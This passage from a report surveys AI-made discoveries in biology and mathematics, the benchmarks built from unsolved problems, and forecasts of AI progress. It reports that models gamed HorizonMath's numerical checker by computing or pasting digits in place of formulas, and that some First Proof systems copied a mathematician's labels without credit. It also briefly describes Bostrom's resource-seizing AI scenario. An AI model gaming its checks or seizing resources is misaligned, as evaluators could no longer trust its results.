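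Part of the system was also already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described the reverse transcriptase in one giant phage and the stretch of DNA beside it. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the other two parts.

### The Copenhagen group's claim

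Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same 2022 data as Anthropic. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a paper about the enzymes.

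The dispute resembles the one over Navier–Stokes, but Mestre told CNN that he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks information about it may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to them. If that is accurate, it rules out the first explanation. Outsiders can't check this without the training records, but they could repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. Success would clear Anthropic of the suspicion, although failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

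The second explanation has some support. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. They knew that reverse transcriptases were a promising place to look. But choosing a promising area is different from noticing one pattern among thousands of candidates. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees "a real shift" in the agents having to judge for themselves what was interesting.

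If Mestre's account is right, ART was new to the published literature but already known to some people, as Penadés's mechanism was. Matching Penadés's result counted in the AI system's favour because he had kept it to himself and was using it as a test. Mestre had given his result to the model's maker, so a similar match raises suspicion.

### Vaults in bacteria

In November, Anthropic's biologists published a second result, with firmer experimental support. Vaults are hollow particles, and human cells contain thousands of them. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they do. Each consists of 78 copies of a single protein. Researchers knew of related proteins in bacteria and phages, but nobody had shown that these also form vaults.

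In *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules*, Athukoralage, Yoon and colleagues report searching about 15 billion proteins and finding relatives of the vault protein in 29 major groups of bacteria and four of archaea, another kind of single-celled organism. Claude then helped choose 44 genes to test in *E. coli*, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Fifteen produced proteins that the scientists could purify. Thomas reports in *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D* that seven of these formed particles that looked right under an electron microscope, and that more detailed imaging confirmed the shape of four. The preprint's summary lists eight proteins that formed vaults, apparently because it relies on a different test.

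The team worked out the structure of one phage vault in detail. It has 96 copies of its protein and holds about 25% more than a human vault. The scientists could make larger vaults by adding segments to the protein, and these might one day carry drugs.

Claude acted more like an assistant here. It processed the microscope images under the scientists' direction and produced a first complete model in 34 hours, a job that usually takes weeks. It also made mistakes. One protocol it proposed delayed the project by two weeks, and leaving out a step led to a structure mixed with its own mirror image.

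Outside experts gave most of the credit to the laboratory work. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) quotes Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas, who wasn't surprised by the database search because earlier studies had pointed to such proteins. He considered the proof that they assemble to be the advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and recently became an adviser to the project, found it hard to say how much was due to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

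Mestre has objected to this result too. He says he had been using Claude to develop software that models how such proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults, and he finds the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its analysis. The overlap is weaker evidence of a leak here than in the ART case, because other scientists had already published the idea that the bacterial proteins form vault-like structures.

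### Whether other researchers use the result

The vault experiments are much better evidence of a contribution than the workshop's scores, because researchers can directly observe whether the particles form. The particles formed in *E. coli*, but it is still unknown whether they form in their natural hosts or do anything there. An experiment also can't show that a true result is important.

Use by other researchers is better evidence of importance. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists around the world rely on its predictions, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. However, AlphaFold is a specialised system trained on decades of measurements, not a general model that chose a question and answered it.

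Wide use doesn't guarantee that a result is correct. A 2006 paper in *Nature* about a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease had more than 2,000 citations before its authors retracted it in 2024 over manipulated images. Use is most convincing when it would fail if the result were wrong, for example when another laboratory makes the phage vaults and loads them with a drug.

The newer results are too recent for much of this, though Penadés's group began to investigate one of the co-scientist's other hypotheses, which the researchers hadn't thought of themselves. That may be the more interesting part of the experiment, since the group didn't already have the answer. The first independent check on ART could come from Copenhagen. If Mestre publishes his data and they agree with Anthropic's, they will strengthen the evidence that the system is real but weaken the company's claim to have found it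 first.

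## Tests made from unsolved problems

Most of the results described so far became public because someone chose to announce them. In his 2026 lecture Tao said, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. Outsiders can't tell how many other problems the model failed to solve, what all the attempts cost or how much a person helped.

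A test can supply this information if its organisers name the problems in advance, give every model the same budget and report every outcome. Marking the answers is difficult because nobody can write an answer key for an unsolved problem. First Proof avoids this difficulty by asking questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published. Three other tests use problems that nobody has solved, and use a program to check the model's answers. In FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath, the model returns a number, a mathematical object or an algorithm. In FrontierMath Erdős, it must return a proof in Lean.

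### First Proof: answers withheld by their authors

On 6 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and posted encrypted answers, to be unlocked a week later. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, or steps in a longer argument, and many weren't important enough to publish on their own. Anyone could try the questions with any model.

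The organisers set no formal grading scheme, and experts discussed the submissions online. In the organisers' own tests, public models confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI entered a model it was still training and said that at least six of its answers were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one of the six.

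The rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, but the organisers had no way to enforce this. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people picked the best of several attempts for some problems, and that the company's process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers found some submissions nearly impossible to check, and that it could sometimes be hard to tell how much the mathematicians had guided the AI.

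For the second round, in June, the organisers therefore ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs, built here by academic teams, that call publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new problems, with no human input. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections that the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make without checking them again.

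Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) gives the best system's score as six, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it as "six or seven".

One of the problems shows why the grading needed experts. It involves a set of weights that add up to 1 and a biased coin toss for each weight, with probability p of heads. The task was to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the ones whose coins land heads have a probability of at least p of adding up to at least p. This fails for p = 0.4, because with three equal weights at least two coins must land heads to reach that total, and the probability of that is only 0.352. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up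 to 1/3. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did not find their result but proved the inequality for values such as 1/3, 1/4 and 2/7, some of which appeared to be new. The referees passed its solution, although it would have failed a comparison with the mathematicians' answer.

A problem whose answer is unpublished may still be solvable by a published method. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had already published a proof of a theorem about paper Möbius bands, and he contributed a variant of that theorem. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and some even copied his terms and labels without giving him credit. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism. But on a problem about randomly disturbed heat flow, which had taken its authors four to five weeks, one system found a correct proof by a different method that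 impressed the referees.

First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system, even though the organisers now allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Costs also fell.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, total cost | $117 | $36 |
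| ProofCouncil, total cost | about $3,200 | $1,888 |

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil could call several models, including Astra. Its two extra solutions therefore came from spending about 50 times as much, not from using a wholly different model. A harness built on the openly available model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none of the problems.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

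Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. It was first released early in 2026 with 14 problems. The mathematicians who contribute the problems also rate how significant a solution would be. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* gives an example from each of the four tiers.

| Tier | What the model has to find |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Graphs that establish a lower bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
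| Solid result | A family of surfaces of a particular type with as many singular points as one likes |
| Major advance | A polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a symmetry group called M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A method for deciding whether a knot comes undone if one strand passes through another once |

Problems like the polynomial one suit automatic checking because a computer can quickly test any candidate, even though mathematicians have searched for a solution without success. When a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and a program runs it on large cases that nobody has solved. Success on these cases is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

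The contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted their problems, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They guessed that the best-placed specialist would need between a week and ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of solving one, though many warned that these guesses might be worthless.

At launch, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers. On the open versions, they sometimes recognised that the problem was unsolved and gave up, as GPT-5.2 did when Barreto and Price told it that an Erdős problem was open.

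Some of the 14 original problems have since been solved and removed, but Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives no running total. The benchmark had grown to 50 problems by the time Adamczewski and Bloom described it. They say Epoch withdrew two problems in July because the checking programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

Epoch listed in advance the circumstances that would make a solution less impressive, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards later. These include a person supplying the main idea, an overlooked paper that already contained most of the solution, and a company running a brute-force search on a supercomputer for a month.

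### HorizonMath: matching twenty digits

HorizonMath, from a team based largely at the University of Oxford, also consists of problems whose answers a program can check. It began with 100 problems, and in an early report Salis credits GPT-5.4 Pro with two candidate solutions to unsolved ones. The current version, described in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), has 113 problems, including ten with known answers that serve as a comparison.

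The method of checking depends on what the problem asks for.

- **A formula for a number.** The program calculates the formula's value and compares it with a reference value to as many as 20 digits.
- **A better record.** The program scores the proposed construction, which has to beat the best published one.
- **An object that may or may not exist.** The program tests every required property.

For example, one problem defines a number by a complicated integral and gives its value as about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

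Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the reference value to 140 digits. A formula that matched the five decimal places in the prompt by luck would have about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of also matching the next 15. Wang and colleagues still call a match of this kind a conjecture until someone proves it. In this case their paper also outlines a derivation.

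A model could pass the numerical check without finding a formula, by writing a program that computes the integral or by typing in its digits. A second language model therefore inspects each answer for forbidden operations. It rejected 43 numerically correct answers from GPT-5.4 Pro and 50 from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. Without this filter, most of each model's score would have come from cheating. The filter can make mistakes, so experts also checked the solutions that Wang and colleagues present as new.

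Models have solved six of the 103 problems without known answers. GPT-5.4 Pro found the integral formula, improved a bound on Ramsey numbers and found an arrangement of 128 thin triangles with an area 4.9% smaller than AlphaEvolve's record. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved the same three problems and found formulas for three more constants. It solved 13 of the 113 problems in total, including seven of the ten with known answers. It had one attempt at each problem and averaged about 37,000 tokens per problem, so the low score doesn't show what it could do with more time.

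### FrontierMath Erdős: prove it or disprove it

Most open problems are about whether a general statement is true, which no single number or object can establish. A program that checks answers also can't credit a proof that the requested object doesn't exist. For example, one HorizonMath problem is to find three Latin squares of order 10, grids in which every row and column contains each digit once, such that overlaying any two produces all 100 pairs of digits. If no such trio exists, a model that proved this would still fail the problem.

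FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026, avoids both limitations by accepting a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then open on his website. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, and only included those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This selection addresses his earlier objection that the problems on the site vary too much to serve as a benchmark.

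Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per conjecture and ended the attempt after $300 of computing or 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Comparator checked every proof.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, Claude Fable 5, its successor Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none.

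One of Astra's two solutions concerns infinite graphs. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that connected points have different colours. Suppose every finite part of a graph can be made bipartite by removing a few connections, and the number removed may grow with the size of the part, but very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the growth is slow enough. In its other solution, Astra proved that if you add each pair of numbers in a set of n whole numbers and multiply all the sums together, the number of different primes dividing the product must grow faster than log n.

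A model that scores zero here may have found an argument but failed to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relied on standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. The conjectures were also those still open in August 2026, after AI systems had settled famous Erdős problems such as the unit distance conjecture.

### What the budget and the failures reveal

Enforcing the budget changed Astra's score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked the model's spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, they removed a third solution because it had cost $405.

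That solution settles a 1931 problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest member can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. The proof is just as valid at a cost of $405, but counting it would have meant judging Astra by a more generous limit than the stated one.

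Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These brought the total to five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring nearly bipartite graphs (problem 74) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Primes dividing sums of pairs (126) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Sets with different sums (1) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Trees inside graphs (548) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
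| Possible growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern (571) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. In the cheapest run, AI solved an important Erdős problem for $47, so a report of that run alone would be true but misleading. On the original terms, with a success rate of 3% at $300 an attempt, the expected cost per success is about $10,000.

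Astra was more reliable on some conjectures than others, settling two every time it tried but needing three attempts for each of two more. Epoch completed two to five attempts on each of 56 unsolved conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and none succeeded. Repeating modest attempts therefore seems unlikely to solve most of the list, although these extra runs weren't systematic enough to show what a much larger budget would achieve.

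### Why the scores differ so much

Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems in October at an average cost of $3.60 per problem, but only 3% of the Erdős conjectures on a budget of up to $300 each. Part of the gap comes from having to write proofs in Lean, but the choice of problems probably matters more. Every First Proof problem has a fairly short proof that somebody has already found. Bloom set no upper limit on difficulty, and some of the conjectures he chose may remain open for decades.

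| Test | Who chooses the problems | Main cost of running it | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof | Mathematicians, from their unpublished work | About 30 expert referees per round | Specialists judge the proof correct or easily repaired |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Mathematicians, from questions they want answered | Writing a separate checker for each problem | The object works, or there is strong evidence that it does |
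| HorizonMath | AI agents search the literature, then experts select | Little, because the problems and checkers are free to use | A valid new record or object, or a very likely formula |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom alone | Up to $300 per attempt | The Lean statement is true, or its negation is |

First Proof gives the fullest assessment because its referees also consider originality, clarity and credit to earlier work, but they must repeat the process for every new system. FrontierMath Erdős gives the most certain verdict on correctness and leaves people to judge everything else. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. Bloom's selection also reflects his own taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which all sums of pairs differ, so one insight could conceivably settle several at once.

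### After the solutions come out

New questions protect a test from memorised answers only until someone publishes a solution. First Proof releases everything after each round, so its organisers have to find ten more problems every time and can't give a later model the same test. There was also some risk before publication, because in the first round the organisers tried their questions on commercial models whose providers kept the conversations for up to 30 days. In the second round they used only services that promised to keep nothing.

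FrontierMath: Open Problems drops each problem once someone solves it. Epoch AI accepts that this means models can't be compared by their scores, and prefers to report the most significant tier in which AI has solved a problem.

The HorizonMath paper published two candidate solutions from GPT-5.4 Pro in the spring, so they were already public when GPT-5.6 Sol solved the same problems. The later model may have worked them out independently, or it may have seen them in training. Its three additional formulas are better evidence of progress.

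Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing from FrontierMath Erdős any conjecture settled before a model's training data ends, then comparing all models on the rest. Bloom has already posted sketches of the five solutions. Without those five conjectures, Astra's score in the original run falls from two to zero, the same as the other four models, so the reduced test can't distinguish between the models.

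## What a discovery says about the general ability to reason

An AI system can settle an open problem without reasoning well in general. It may have combined known methods, made so many attempts that one succeeded, or worked in one of the few fields where a program can check the answer. Each explanation fits only some of the results so far.

### Joining known methods

Many AI proofs are largely new arrangements of existing ideas. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, relied on a 1964 theorem about towers of number fields. According to 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times article, Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, regards the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created.

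But people's proofs build on such structures too. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, even if the final arrangement is new. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt describes a problem that he heard about in 2016, made no progress on, and solved in 2024 using a result that other mathematicians had proved only the year before. He sees no sharp line between applying a known technique and inventing one, since a new technique may be a hundred known things put together. He tries to have a new idea in every paper but doesn't always manage it, and he thinks most people have few new ideas.

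Most human discoveries would fail a test that gave no credit for combining known ideas. Litt suggests asking whether a proof would be exciting if a person had written it, or waiting five years and counting the new results that use its ideas. The proof of the Kakeya conjecture over finite number systems does very well on the second measure, because it introduced a method that mathematicians have used widely since. The unit distance disproof looks promising on both measures so far. Gowers would have recommended it to a leading journal, and others soon used related techniques on the sum-product problem.

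GPT-6 Astra produced six solutions to problem 74, which is about colouring nearly bipartite graphs, and Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among them. The four proofs of problem 126 also contain three distinct arguments, though the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. This was only a first look, but it suggests that Astra searches among methods, since a system that only recited a proof from its training data would presumably produce much the same argument each time.

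It isn't yet clear whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis goes further than this. Keating's first impression, according to Hindustan Times, was that it uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof of the weaker 7/8 limit. James Maynard thinks it's too early to say how much of the newer proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

Litt thinks the same problem can measure reasoning in a person and mostly knowledge in a model. A person who needs an unfamiliar intermediate result has to guess that it exists and then prove it or look it up, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has absorbed the literature may already know the result.

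Some evidence from Epoch supports him. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems rated each one for background knowledge, length of execution and creativity. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that required more background or longer execution, but its scores did not vary with the creativity rating. GPT-5 showed the same pattern. This may be because a model that knows the right theorem can often solve problems that people find creative.

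### Many attempts and a checker

Researchers describe the effect of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. If its chance of success on each attempt is 0, extra attempts never help. For a benchmark, researchers calculate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and average it over all the problems.

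The ranking of two models can depend on the choice of k. Here is an invented example with ten problems, comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Success rate on problems 1–6 | Success rate on problems 7–10 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 54% | 60% |

The trained model is more than ten times as successful as the untrained one on a single attempt. With 100 attempts, the untrained model solves nearly all the problems, while the trained one never solves the last four.

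In 2025 researchers argued over whether real training works like this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models often solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but no more, and sometimes fewer, when given many attempts (pass@k with large k). The paper concluded that the training hadn't produced fundamentally new reasoning patterns and that the trained models stayed within the limits of their base models.

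*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why training might stall there. A model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and those are the problems that require a new way of reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this. It also proposes a fair test, under which training has extended a model's limits if the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve in the same large number of attempts.

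A high pass@k can overstate what a base model can do, though. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. A proof is much harder to guess, so pass@k is better evidence of ability when Lean checks a whole argument than when a program checks one number.

A model that is little use for finding proofs can also become useful by getting more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and every one must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the argument about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time.

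Litt said in the interview that he expected models of the time could settle some mildly interesting conjectures if given a million attempts each ("pass at 1 million"). Astra needed far fewer attempts on much harder problems. It made repeated attempts on 61 of Bloom's chosen conjectures, and 14 of the 192 completed attempts succeeded, or 7%. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the probability of settling problem 74 in all six attempts would be about 1 in 7 million. Luck therefore can't explain that result, although it may have played a part in the two conjectures that Astra settled in only one of three attempts.

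The failures don't look like bad luck either. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, the probability that all 172 of Astra's attempts on 56 other conjectures would fail was only 3%. To find out whether reinforcement learning gave Astra its ability or only made an existing ability reliable, OpenAI would have to try the base model on the same conjectures.

Making many attempts is also a poor explanation for how AI systems find long proofs. If an argument has 50 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible routes, far too many to try. The 2.7 million messages that OpenAI counted in its Navier–Stokes run are tiny by comparison, and they weren't separate attempts, since the agents built on one another's results. A checker lets a system discard its mistakes, but the system still has to choose promising steps.

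The number of attempts a model can make probably matters most for neglected problems. Litt points out that some problems use terms that perhaps ten people understand, so an easy question can stay open because none of them has had time for it. A model can easily try the obvious first idea on thousands of such questions. But Litt noticed that different models tended to solve the same benchmark problems. A million copies of one model may therefore try fewer different approaches to a hard problem than a much smaller number of mathematicians would.

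### Beyond fields with cheap checks

The narrowness explanation is harder to dismiss. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability," in which recent gains from reinforcement learning depend largely on tasks that have objective answers and automatic verifiers. Mathematics and programming have both, but most human work doesn't.

Litt expected models' abilities to vary even within mathematics. He found them better than he was at proving inequalities, where writing code helps and training examples are probably plentiful. In algebraic geometry, they seemed to look for a similar result in the literature and add one or two steps.

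That gap may already have narrowed. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said the result had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties, according to 72news.ru. But experts hadn't yet verified the proof, and Kim wasn't sure that anyone understood it.

Forecasting is a useful test outside mathematics because nobody can check a prediction on the day it's made. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he used to doubt that language models were suited to it, partly because they seemed bad at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind on that point, and he now thinks they are close to the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, a company that makes an AI forecaster.

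The results mostly support him. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest to predict world events. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Three days earlier, BenWilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) had reported that professional forecasters were still slightly ahead in a different Metaculus tournament, held in the spring.

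This is only moderate evidence that mathematical ability carries over. Forecasts can be checked once the events play out. Developers can also test a system on past events by giving it only earlier news, comparing its forecast with what happened, and repeating the process with improved instructions. Even if the same models improve at mathematics and forecasting, both gains may come from larger models rather than from practice on proofs.

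Open-ended research, however, provides evidence that the ability is narrow. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but made no real progress on the research questions. The unreadable manuscripts in OpenAI's October release also fit this explanation, because Lean can be used to reward correct proofs but not readable ones.

### Asking questions and building theories

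Even in mathematics, writing proofs is only part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and they quote Litt's remark that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

In the Epoch interview, Litt says that an interesting new definition, a good question, a newly noticed phenomenon or the beginnings of a theory would impress him more than another solved problem. He says mathematicians "make friends" with a new kind of object by working through examples until they have some intuition about it. A model can read a paper about the object, but he doubts it could develop this familiarity without further training.

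In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee gives the example of MRI scans, which once required patients to lie still for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s, researchers developed compressed sensing, a mathematical method for reconstructing an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Manderscheid believes that today's models could have sped up this work with people involved, but wouldn't have known to ask the right questions. Nobody has tested this, and testing it would be hard now that the method is in every model's training data.

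There are a few signs that AI systems can find some worthwhile questions on their own. Claude noticed the repeats beside an unusual enzyme gene without being told to look for them, and some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed several of its October problems itself. But nobody has a quick way to score a question. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add very little to mathematics. All of them might pass Lean's proof check, so training a model only on whether proofs pass would not teach it to favor theorems that matter.

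Litt didn't expect mathematics to be a special case. He thought mathematical research needs the same creativity, learning and months of sustained effort as other valuable work. If he is right, models that are very good at research mathematics should soon be good at much else. He allowed that he might be wrong, and that mathematics could then advance well before other fields. The evidence from 2026 somewhat favours this second possibility, since models have settled famous conjectures but still struggle with open-ended research.

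### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning

People who worry about dangerous AI had been using the Riemann hypothesis as an example for years. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that is told to prove it and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to have as much power as possible for the task. The example illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal can lead a very capable system to seize resources. It doesn't imply that any system able to prove the hypothesis would behave this way.

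Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate for AI safety, drew a more direct conclusion from Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI quotes him calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He said it was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level isn't enriched enough for an ordinary nuclear weapon, but most of the enrichment work is done by that stage.

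Naming a sign in advance helps because it stops people from deciding afterwards that the achievement was easy. But a mathematical proof is a good warning only if the ability behind it also makes a system dangerous, just as canaries could warn miners because the same gas harms birds and people. In the same article, Timothy B. Lee raises the possibility that it doesn't. The skill might not generalise far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a model that solves the hardest problems in them might still struggle to plan a wedding.

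The possibility Lee raises would be only partly reassuring. Programming is one of the abstract subjects he mentions, and models that can find and exploit software flaws are dangerous even if they are bad at other tasks, such as planning weddings. He also notes that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of making AI models more capable, so the breakthrough might foreshadow faster progress in AI, though he says nobody knows. The proof is weaker evidence of what an AI system can do alone than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests, because a professional number theorist chose the approach and guided Claude.

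### Forecasts that missed

Few people expected the proof so soon. In October 2026, a month before it came, Tao did not expect a solution before 2050 and thought it would take people working with a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics, according to The New Indian Express. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%.

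Litt had predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously within ten years, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being resolved by anyone in that time. But he correctly expected a proof to resemble the known one for curves over finite number systems. Alpöge's argument descends from Stepanov's work on that case. Litt's first prediction may still be correct as worded, since people steered both the Navier–Stokes and the Riemann efforts to some extent.

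Other forecasts can look bad to readers who don't know the rules for judging them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 40% for 2030 and only 2% for 2027. His 2% will probably look sensible, because a solution counts only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it, at least two years after publication.

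Mayland based the 40% figure mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about two months after that period ended.

Forecasts on the public site Metaculus have a mixed record. In late 2025, users gave a 38% chance on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On another question, the median date for the next solution by anyone was July 2030 (Metaculus, 2021). But forecasters had already given a 58% chance on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* (Metaculus), and that forecast looks much better now.

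One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But Tao, Litt and the superforecasters all erred in the same direction. Either Claude and Alpöge produced the new mathematics that Tao and many others had expected the solution to need, or existing tools were enough and people had overestimated the problem's difficulty. The first would be much stronger evidence of AI's ability to reason. Litt had already said that when AI solves a problem, it is partly a sign that the AI is capable and partly a sign that the problem is easy.
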